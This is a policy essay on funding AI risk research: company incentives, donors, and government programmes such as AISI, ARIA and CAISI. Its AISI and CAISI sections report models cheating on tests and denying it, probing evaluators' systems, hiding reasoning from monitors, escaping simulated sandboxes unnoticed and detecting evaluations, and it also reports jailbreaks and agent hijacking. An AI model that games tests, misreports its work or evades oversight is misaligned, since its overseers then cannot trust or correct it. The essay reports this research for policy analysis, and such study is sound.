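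| Higher fines for accidents | Raises it | Lower profits |
| Subsidy to the agencies | Raises it if they do some safety training themselves | Public money |
| Subsidy to the provider | Raises it if the agencies do none themselves | Public money |

A subsidy to the provider mostly replaces the agencies' own spending while they are still doing their own safety training. It may still save money overall, because one round of training serves every agency. A moderate audit of the provider has the same advantage without using public funds for the training.

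Making the provider liable for accidents doesn't always increase safety. If the government only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody does any more safety work. Adding new liability usually increases safety, but it can reduce safety if most accidents are ones that training can't prevent, because the provider and the agencies then earn less from each sale and have less reason to invest.

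Free open-weight models give the agencies more bargaining power. Tsoy finds that these models lower the provider's fees without changing how much safety training it does, as long as it stays in business. Agencies that switch to an open-weight model generally end up with less safe chatbots, because no provider does extra training on behalf of them all.

### Harms that never reach the company

All these incentives depend on accidents hurting the company. A fraudster might use a travel agency's chatbot to write convincing messages and empty the bank account of someone who was never the agency's customer, and the agency may never hear about it. If companies bear only 1% of the harm from their chatbots and β is 1, the formulas imply that they aim for a tenth of the safety they would choose if they bore all of it, which makes avoidable accidents ten times as common.

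Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and assumes that more safety data steadily reduces accidents. That assumption is reasonable for rude answers and bad advice, but much less so for an AI that behaves well in training and later sabotages its developer. Tsoy also treats the agencies as identical and assumes that AI doesn't let one drive out the others.

An appendix extends the model to harms that consumers suffer and companies don't pay for. Counting these harms doesn't always increase the ideal amount of safety spending. Safer chatbots are cheaper to run, so agencies sell more. If each sale causes some harm that training can't remove, the extra sales can do more damage than the training prevents.

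In the model, "investment" means training that makes a company's own product safer. Tsoy's results therefore support leaving much of this work to companies, with some auditing. They give no reason to expect companies to pay for public goods such as a published method for detecting sabotage.

### Safety research that improves products

Companies often have the most reason to fund research that makes their models more capable. In 2022 OpenAI researchers trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on human feedback, by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind they preferred. People liked its answers better than those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Irving and other safety researchers had helped develop the technique, which became central to ChatGPT.

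Critics seem right that this safety research sped up the race it was meant to make safer. Its defenders also seem right that a capable model that ignores instructions would be worse, and that companies would probably have found the technique anyway.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead the team.

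For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed six people familiar with the team, who said OpenAI never came close to providing the promised compute. They said the team received a far smaller share through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

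Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model, and they emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the 20%.

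Kahn's sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the shortage existed from the start or grew worse after the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023. But Leike's public account supports the main point, and OpenAI has had a strong reason to publish figures that would refute it.

The promise was also too vague to enforce. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute tripled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.2% of the total three years later. A useful promise would give a number of chip-hours per quarter and let an outside auditor check it.

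A similar dispute arose in 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because OpenAI decides how its teams are organised and what to disclose about them.

### What companies publish

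A company that pays for in-house research also decides which results to publish. As with drug trials, some unfavourable results may never appear, and nobody outside an AI company knows how many it withholds.

If a company buried something important, its employees could say so, though that takes some courage. Until 2024 OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this and was embarrassed by it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers said this would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI defended the decision (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

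A month later OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, including METR, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. Agreeing on publication before anyone knows the results is a good idea, since the company can't invent a special rule for a finding it dislikes. But the scheme is a voluntary pilot, and OpenAI could decline to renew it.

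### Grants from companies to outsiders

Companies can avoid some of these problems by funding outside researchers. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a US developer, offered grants for safety research on open-weight models, each worth up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for customising models. For comparison, $50,000 would rent about three H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each.

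Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics such as safeguards that survive when someone modifies a model, and ways to estimate the most harm a model could do after release. A model that can find a software flaw can help a defender repair it or an attacker exploit it, so the company also proposes training a model on skills that should mainly help defenders, such as sorting alerts by urgency, and then measuring how much the training improves both defence and attack. Researchers would also have to check that the model hadn't just learned to hide its attacking skills during tests.

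The scheme suits the company. It had just released two open-weight models, the credits probably cost it less than their face value, and the recipients learn to use its product. But the company explicitly welcomes results showing that lasting safeguards are impossible, even though such results would be awkward for a company that releases open-weight models.

OpenAI gave up more control over the $7.5 million it contributed to The Alignment Project. This is about a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million, and most projects receive between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI says its contribution doesn't influence the selection process and funds more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. The company still benefits from any useful results, but it can't steer the grants towards questions it prefers.

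Google DeepMind shares a $10 million fund with donors and a public agency for research on multi-agent safety, which concerns what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. No developer has much reason to pay for this research alone, because problems may arise between different companies' agents. A shared fund also limits any one funder's influence, provided that the partners really take part in choosing the projects.

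These sums are small for companies this large. Coefficient Giving gave one new organisation more than 20 times what OpenAI gave The Alignment Project.

### Coefficient's grant to Resolution

That organisation is Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research that Irving launched in 2026 with colleagues from AISI and from Timaeus, a small research group that applies mathematics to how neural networks learn. Coefficient's grant is $160 million, roughly two years of AISI's planned core budget. The base amount is $108 million, including a small sum for Resolution to pass on to other researchers. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs.

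Resolution wants stronger reasons for confidence than companies now have. Developers mostly train a model, test it and fix the faults they find. Irving doubts that this will be enough for systems more capable than their supervisors. In an interview with Reed (2026), he recalled a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. When the team later trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. Nobody can yet test whether today's training will similarly fail to carry over to superintelligence.

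Resolution will therefore combine mathematics with experiments. It plans to study methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a less capable judge picks the winner. A mathematician might prove that, with enough training, the best strategy is to tell the truth. Experimenters could then check whether real neural networks learn that strategy. A proof that debate fails would also be useful, because companies could stop relying on debate and the proof might strengthen the case for slowing down.

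The founders don't think any single approach is very likely to succeed, so they plan to try many. If five approaches each had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one would work about two times in three. But the chances are probably linked, since all five could fail for the same reason, such as running out of time.

Irving left AISI for family reasons, not because he thought government was the wrong place for research. In *Reflections on AISI* he says he was moving back to California, calls AISI his favourite job so far and urges others to apply. The founders' reasons for independence mainly concern AI companies. The founders want to be free to raise the alarm if alignment turns out to be very hard, and they think that inside a company they would be drawn into its more urgent work.

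Private money had practical advantages. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, much faster than NIH funds an ordinary application. Resolution can also pay well above academic and nonprofit rates, though it won't match the shares that frontier developers offer. Six weeks is very little time to check a plan of this size, but Coefficient reduced its risk by attaching conditions to a third of the money, and the founders already had long records in the field.

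One drawback of Coefficient's grant is that some of the money moved several researchers to Resolution from the alignment team at AISI, a public body that was already doing this work. Resolution's founders acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that they may be competing with other new organisations for them. Irving would like more recruits to come from companies. He told Reed that the large safety teams there face diminishing returns and that many of their members should join governments or nonprofits, though it would probably be bad if they all left at once. He also said that governments sometimes listen only to other governments, which gives public bodies an advantage that private funding can't provide.

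Resolution will still depend on AI companies for its tools. It plans to automate much of its research with frontier models, so part of the grant will probably go to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The founders also expect that companies may be unwilling or unable to share their newest models with outsiders who lack good security. Methods for automating alignment research could also help automate capability research. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after reviewing its results for dangerous uses.

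### Relying on a few donors

Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far. The field as a whole also depends heavily on a few donors. If Coefficient commits $1 billion in 2026, it will provide more than half of the $1.8 billion that donors are expected to give. Together, Coefficient, Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation would provide nearly nine-tenths, although the figures for the last two are rough estimates.

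A large donor can disappear suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, began making grants in February 2022. By September it had committed about $160 million to various causes, including AI safety. In November his exchange collapsed. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised, and some recipients later had to return money they had received.

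Even a reliable donor can misjudge a proposal. Suppose a donor has an even chance of rejecting a good but unusual idea. If ten equally rich donors judged it independently, all ten would reject it about once in 1,000 cases. If one donor controlled all the money, the idea would be rejected half the time. Real donors read the same reports and talk to one another, so the difference is smaller, but it is still a good reason to want more donors.

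The new Transformative AI Fund, which aims to support early projects, is starting with about $1 million, a thousandth of what Coefficient expects to commit. Coefficient could reduce the field's dependence on its own judgement by giving more money to smaller funds like this one, and Resolution's regranting budget is a small step in that direction. But whoever chooses the regranters still has a good deal of influence over what they fund.

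### Donors with money in AI companies

Some of the largest donors also have a financial interest in the companies whose risks they pay people to study. The clearest example is the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). If its stake in the company were worth $100 billion, a safety finding that delayed a product and lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the foundation $1 billion, as much as it had promised to give away in a year.

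The people who run the foundation have the same conflict. According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, only two of the foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. One of them is Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who joined in September 2026. OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general to appoint another such director by late October. Christiano's expertise may matter more than his single vote, but most of the foundation's directors still have duties to OpenAI's investors.

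Coefficient's ties to AI companies are looser. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who led Coefficient at the time, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. None of this shows that Coefficient has favoured either company. Resolution's founders chose independence partly so that they could criticise both companies.

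Such ties will probably become more common. Anthropic's stock market listing could make many of its employees rich, and safety organisations hope that some will become donors. These donors could sell their shares before paying for research on the company, or give to a fund where other people choose the grants. Selling the shares would remove the financial conflict, but the donors would still be judging the work of their friends and former colleagues.

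## What government research programmes have achieved

Governments can also have a financial stake in AI companies. According to HM Treasury's announcement, the October 2026 package gave AISI an extra £120 million and put another £60 million into the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI companies. This conflict of interest is small for AISI so far, because the most capable models come from American and Chinese companies.

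The main public programmes on AI risk, described below, all began in 2023 or later. AISI has produced most of their published results.

| Programme | Began | Money | Who chooses the work | Models and compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | 2023 | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year, plus £120m over an unstated period | Its own staff | Unreleased models by agreement, and priority on public supercomputers |
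| The Alignment Project (UK-led) | 2025 | £27m, partly from companies and donors | AISI, with outside experts | Compute for some grantees |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA, UK) | 2024 | £59m | A programme director | Ordinary access |
| CAISI (US) | 2023 | $11.0m in 2026 | Commerce Department officials | Unreleased models by agreement |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | 2023 | $20m, partly from a donor | Panels of scientists | Ordinary access |
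| AI Office safety contracts (EU) | 2025 | About €9m | The European Commission | A legal power to demand access |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | C$50m over five years | A research charity and a government laboratory | Mostly ordinary access |

### What AISI has found

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, according to its *About* page. Few universities have anything comparable. By the end of 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests on models, so other researchers don't have to build their own.

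AISI's core budget is flat for four years, so inflation would slowly reduce its value. Over the same period, DSIT planned to raise ARIA's budget for all subjects from £220 million to £400 million. If the Treasury spreads its extra £120 million for AISI evenly over the four years, AISI will have 50% more to spend.

Some of AISI's results are encouraging. Its testers look for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested, and some companies' models were much better protected than others.

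In July 2026 AISI reported that all five frontier models it had checked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI treats its counts as minimums because its automated detector could miss cases. When a configuration error made one task impossible, one model's persistent attempts to get into AISI's own testing systems set off a security alert, though they did no damage.

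AISI has also researched AI control, which means limiting the harm a model can do even if it has the wrong goals. No developer had such defences in place when this work began, so the researchers simulated them, with one team defending and another attacking. Geoffrey Irving notes in *Reflections on AISI* that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this general kind. He doesn't say that AISI's work caused this, and the companies had their own researchers working on the problem.

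### Models are becoming harder to monitor

AISI published its most substantial result so far on 2 December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that several properties that let people supervise AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers now commonly use a second AI model to monitor an AI agent. The monitor reads the agent's actions, its "chain of thought" (the reasoning it writes down as it works) or both, and can block an action before it does harm.

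Reading a model's chain of thought helps only if the model needs to write its reasoning down. To test how much models can do without writing, the researchers gave them mathematics problems and allowed no written working. They rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. Until recently, the hardest problems any tested model could solve this way would take the student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. These times are estimates of difficulty, and solving a mathematics problem is different from planning sabotage, but a model that can do more without writing can also leave more of its reasoning out of the chain of thought.

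A second test measured whether models could keep specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers always gave an explicit instruction, so the results don't show how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

In a third test, the researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

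The 45% figure for Mythos 5.2 excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting every run, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% (0.45 × 0.36). The newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, scored 32%, so the scores don't rise steadily. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

AISI also found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This affects AISI's own methods. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. AISI still thinks monitoring is useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

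The study also shows that a public body can move fairly quickly. In May, AISI published *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on 25 expert interviews to set out how oversight might weaken. Seven months later, AISI had measurements from its tests of new models.

### Would a company have published this?

Companies had already published some of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a chapter of nearly 30 pages on monitorability, including a section on AISI's tests. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was significantly harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and Google DeepMind said much the same about its Gemini 4 Argon.

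In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied what makes models' chains of thought harder to monitor, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) and some design changes help models reason without writing their reasoning down. Later training can make models better at controlling what they write. They concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

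A company may therefore reveal such a problem itself, but OpenAI had particular reasons to be open. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report monitorability, and outside researchers were already saying that Astra seemed to reason less in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*), so silence would have been embarrassing. A company without that history, whose model no outsider had examined, would have had much less reason to publish.

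No company could easily have made AISI's comparison between developers. OpenAI would not normally lend Anthropic an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and customers would distrust a ranking made by one of the competitors. AISI could run similar tests on several companies' models and compare them with older models. Its independence had limits, though. It reported the trend publicly but did not disclose which company made DERWENT.

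### The Alignment Project

AISI also funds outside research. The largest scheme is The Alignment Project, whose funders include the British and Canadian institutes, ARIA, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several donors, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. About 7% of applications succeeded, compared with roughly 20% at NIH.

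The first round was only slightly quicker than a typical NIH grant. AISI opened it on 30 July 2025 and planned to make decisions in November. The official announcement came on 20 February 2026 (Capacity, 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project*), nearly seven months after the launch, although some winners probably heard earlier. Shortlisted applicants got four weeks with a "research sponsor" who helped them improve their proposals. This took time, but it may have kept good ideas by researchers new to the subject from being rejected.

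AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their progress. A team with a one-year grant of £600,000 would need to cover about £50,000 for the first month's work before receiving anything. A university can easily do that, but a new nonprofit might not be able to, and AISI makes advance payments only in exceptional cases.

The doubt over the fund's second round is a bigger worry. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised that the round would open in summer 2026. The fund's own page, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, later said that a similar programme was unlikely that year. AISI still expected to offer other academic grants, but researchers who had prepared for the second round could have lost months.

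AISI's other grants are smaller. It gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to study how AI might disrupt systems such as hospitals and financial markets (AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*), and it runs a £5 million Challenge Fund with the same limit per project. It is too early to judge the alignment grants by their findings, because most of the work began less than a year ago.

### ARIA's change of course

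ARIA, Britain's agency for risky and ambitious research, gives each programme to a director who chooses a goal and has wide freedom over whom to fund. David Dalrymple, a mathematician and computer scientist, designed its Safeguarded AI programme to produce mathematical guarantees of safety.

Suppose an AI system will help balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what must never happen, such as overloading a cable. The AI would then propose a plan along with a proof that the chance of an overload stays below some limit. A simple program would check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote it.

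ARIA planned to give £18 million to one new organisation to develop the AI for this work. In late 2025 it dropped that plan and concentrated on tools for writing and checking the specifications, largely because commercial models had become much better at mathematics and programming. That was probably sensible, since a small public laboratory would have been competing with companies that spend far more. ARIA also deserves credit for changing course so soon, because many grant programmes would have kept to the original plan.

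A proof about a model of the grid holds for the real grid only if the model is accurate, and nobody knows how to write a comparable model of everything a general-purpose assistant might affect. The programme may therefore make AI safer in engineering long before it makes chatbots or research agents safer.

### CAISI and the National Science Foundation

CAISI has a much smaller budget than AISI but has produced useful tests. In 2025 it found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites for its users. An intruder who combined them with another attack could take control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

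In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This gap is too large to dismiss, but the Commerce Department presented the study as evidence of American leadership, and an agency that wants to promote American AI has less reason to publicise the faults of American models.

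In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme for academic research. Its subject was how to keep systems that learn from data, such as robots, safe in unfamiliar conditions. Coefficient Giving shared the cost, and NSF awarded the first $10.9 million late that year.

This is close to what McGinnis proposed. The donor helped decide that there would be a safety programme, and NSF's reviewers judged the proposals. That division of labour seems reasonable, but it leaves the programme vulnerable if either partner loses interest. The results are spread over many academic papers, and it is hard to name one that changed how companies build frontier models, though that may have been too much to expect from $20 million.

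American science funding has since become much less secure. In spring 2025, NSF cancelled more than 1,000 existing grants across many subjects. Congress refused the administration's request to cut the agency's 2026 budget by more than half, but the administration has proposed deep cuts again for 2027, while seeking to more than double CAISI's budget. This would increase funding for national security testing but reduce it for the universities that train the testers.

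Probably little or none of the government's $5 billion pledge for AI in science will pay for AI risk research, so it won't fill this gap. Some of the money could help indirectly, for example by giving academics more computing power, but using AI to discover new materials doesn't make the AI safer.

### Europe and Canada

Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model on the EU market and require the developer to give it access, a power that neither AISI nor CAISI has. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for help with such work, covering chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The contractors are to build tests and assess risks, so the work is partly research and partly preparation for enforcement.

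Although AISI has to ask for access to frontier models, it has so far published much more about them than the EU, which has a legal right to it. The comparison is a little unfair because the EU could not enforce its powers until August 2026, but it suggests that legal access is of limited use without experienced staff who know what to test.

Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a research charity that has long supported AI, gives grants to academics, while the National Research Council carries out projects for the government. Canada spends about a tenth as much a year on its institute as Britain spends on AISI, so it makes sense for Canada to join The Alignment Project rather than duplicate it.

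### Pay and the loss of senior staff

AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, including a special allowance that raises pay well above normal civil service rates. That is a little over half the $335,000 average that Klyman and colleagues gave for company research scientists. Most American civil servants can't earn more than about $197,000.

AISI has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind despite its lower pay. Irving says that its staff have unusual access to government decision-makers. He also found that bureaucracy became less of an obstacle over time, because good results earned the institute more freedom.

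Keeping senior people has been harder. AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior job in its parent department in 2025. Adam Beaumont, from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had just taken on a second role as the prime minister's AI adviser. By August 2026 Beaumont was returning to GCHQ and the government had scrapped the parent department, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Irving and several of the alignment researchers also left that year for Resolution.

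These departures have different causes, and two moved expertise to other parts of government. The monitorability study came out after most of the departures, so they clearly have not stopped AISI from doing good work. But a small institute depends heavily on a few people who know both the technology and the companies, and its next study may need someone who has left.

### Access by consent

British law doesn't require a company to let AISI test an unreleased model. Leading developers agreed to early government testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but Politico reported the following April that several still hadn't given AISI access. Cooperation has since improved. For the monitorability study, AISI tested an unreleased Anthropic model with its safeguards off, whereas METR wasn't able to try the company's unreleased models during its eleven-week assessment.

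AISI may get this access partly because it can't punish anyone. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI wants to work with developers on technical standards and isn't seeking to impose requirements on them. A company will show more to a body that offers free expert advice than to one that might fine it. But a company with something serious to hide can refuse access, and AISI has a reason to stay on good terms with companies it may need to criticise.

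AISI also has to deserve the access. After its agents acted against real people during a cybersecurity test, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reviewed its test designs. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published by AISI, the institute was ready to resume most testing around the start of October. To its credit, AISI published its own failure, but one might have expected real-time monitoring to be in place before the accident.

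### Political steering

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It added a team on criminal misuse and promised closer work with the national security community, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. Ministers said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* noted that the US vice president, JD Vance, had just criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. Later that year MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described Beaumont's appointment as a further step away from safety.

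Fears about AISI's change of name look exaggerated for people mainly worried about losing control of AI. Five months after the change, AISI launched The Alignment Project, whose work on oversight is about as close to the original idea of AI safety as research can be. People mainly worried about discrimination did lose something, because the government changed which harms its experts would study without any new evidence that the neglected ones had become less important.

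The American institute has changed more. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it tasks that included assessing rival countries' AI and resisting foreign regulation of American technology. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), President Trump's September 2026 order on the term "Super Intelligence" applied to every federal department and agency. The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

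Who directs the centre matters more than its new name. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. The move might improve coordination, but it would also put the people who evaluate models closer to the officials who decide which companies may release them, while the criteria for those decisions are secret.

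### How the programmes compare

ARIA has the best protection from politics because the 2022 law that created it prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. AISI has no comparable law, so a new government could close it or change its remit with an announcement. Yet AISI has much better access to frontier models, which has let it make discoveries that ARIA's researchers could not have made.

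| Programme | Independence | Access | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No duty to promote a company, but ministers set its remit | Very good, while companies consent | Months | Growing budget, weak legal protection |
| The Alignment Project | Company money, with AISI overseeing selection | Varies by grantee | About seven months for the first round | Second round in doubt |
| Safeguarded AI | High | Ordinary | Changed course within two years | Strong legal protection |
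| CAISI | Low, and possibly falling | Good, while companies consent | Days to months | Budget may grow, but the remit keeps changing |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | High in choosing projects | Ordinary | Slow | Exposed to large cuts |
| EU AI Office contracts | Independent of companies, but tied to a regulator | Strong on paper | Slow so far | Backed by a statute |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Fairly high for academic grants | Mostly ordinary | Too early to judge | Five-year budget |

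Public bodies can clearly do useful risk research when they have skilled staff and access to the models. The evidence for public grants is weaker, mainly because the programmes are small or recent. A country that wanted to copy AISI would have to recruit first, because a larger budget or a legal right of entry would achieve little without people who can design the tests.

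## Making companies pay for research they do not control

A law could make AI companies pay for risk research and let someone else choose the projects. This would stop companies from waiting for each other to fund public goods and from steering the research away from awkward questions. OpenAI's voluntary pledge of 20% of its compute solved neither problem, because OpenAI chose the work and no outsider could check the amount. Current proposals differ widely in how much choice they leave the company.

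### A levy on compute or revenue

In the simplest scheme, each company pays a tax in proportion to its compute or revenue, and a public body spends the money on research. Profits would be a poor basis for the tax. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Ramzanali's alternatives include taxes on chips, cloud computing, AI revenue and tokens.

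A compute tax would apply even to a laboratory with no revenue, but it would also make a company's own safety experiments more expensive. Exempting those experiments would require tax officials to decide which ones count as safety research.

Even a low levy would raise a lot of money for this field. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to company accounts cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). A 1% levy on that spending would have raised about $56 million that quarter. At that rate, a year's levy would raise roughly eight times what the US government requested for CAISI.

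*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that a tax could pay for AI oversight and that governments could introduce it quickly, since they already know how to assess and collect taxes. The US Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Reconciliation generally excludes measures with only an incidental effect on the budget, so a reconciliation bill could probably fund research grants but couldn't easily make companies give the researchers access to their models.

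Faivre and Cen also warn that the tax may burden the wrong people and that companies may move the taxed activity elsewhere. For example, a developer could raise its prices or train its next model in a country without the tax.

Italy has tried something similar with medicines. Since 2005, its medicines agency has charged drug companies 5% of what they spend promoting their products to doctors. It has used some of the money for independent research, including trials comparing existing drugs, which few companies would fund themselves because their own drug might do worse.

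The main political risk is that legislators will spend the money on something else. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a US bill that would spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund, which technology firms would finance, is for workers, infrastructure and environmental damage. Risk research would have to compete with causes that matter to far more voters.

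### A required share of budgets or compute

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. If its budget divides the same way, a third would be more than five times that share.

If a law made this call binding, the company could still choose which projects to fund. It could spend the whole third on making its chatbot more reliable, which customers would pay for anyway. One advantage of a budget share over a compute share is that it counts salaries, which matters for work that may need very few chips, such as a mathematician's work on a proof.

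The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, proposes that frontier developers devote minimum shares of their compute to particular uses. A developer might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. The group calls its ideas tentative and says it worked on them for most of a week.

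Under this proposal, auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check the shares. The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety work, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. The safety minimum would start at around 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted it on capability research. It would rise only once the arrangement seemed to be producing real safety work.

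The 70% rule has its own loophole. A developer could sell access to a friendly company, which would use the model to generate training data and sell the data back. This would count as serving a customer even though it is effectively capability research. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes barring developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and using interviews with whistleblowers to help catch cheating.

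Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. This is the only part of the proposal that takes the choice of research away from the company, though the company could still pick a nonprofit unlikely to embarrass it. Pooling the donations and having independent scientists divide them would mostly solve that problem.

A government could use incentives instead of fixed minimums. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests that once risk passes a threshold, incentives should move resources from risky automated research towards safety work or wider use of AI.

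### Compulsory insurance

Drivers in most countries must insure against the harm they do to others, and a law could require the same of AI developers. Insurers would then have a financial reason to prevent accidents. They could inspect companies, charge careless ones more, refuse to cover the worst, and pay for research that makes accidents less likely.

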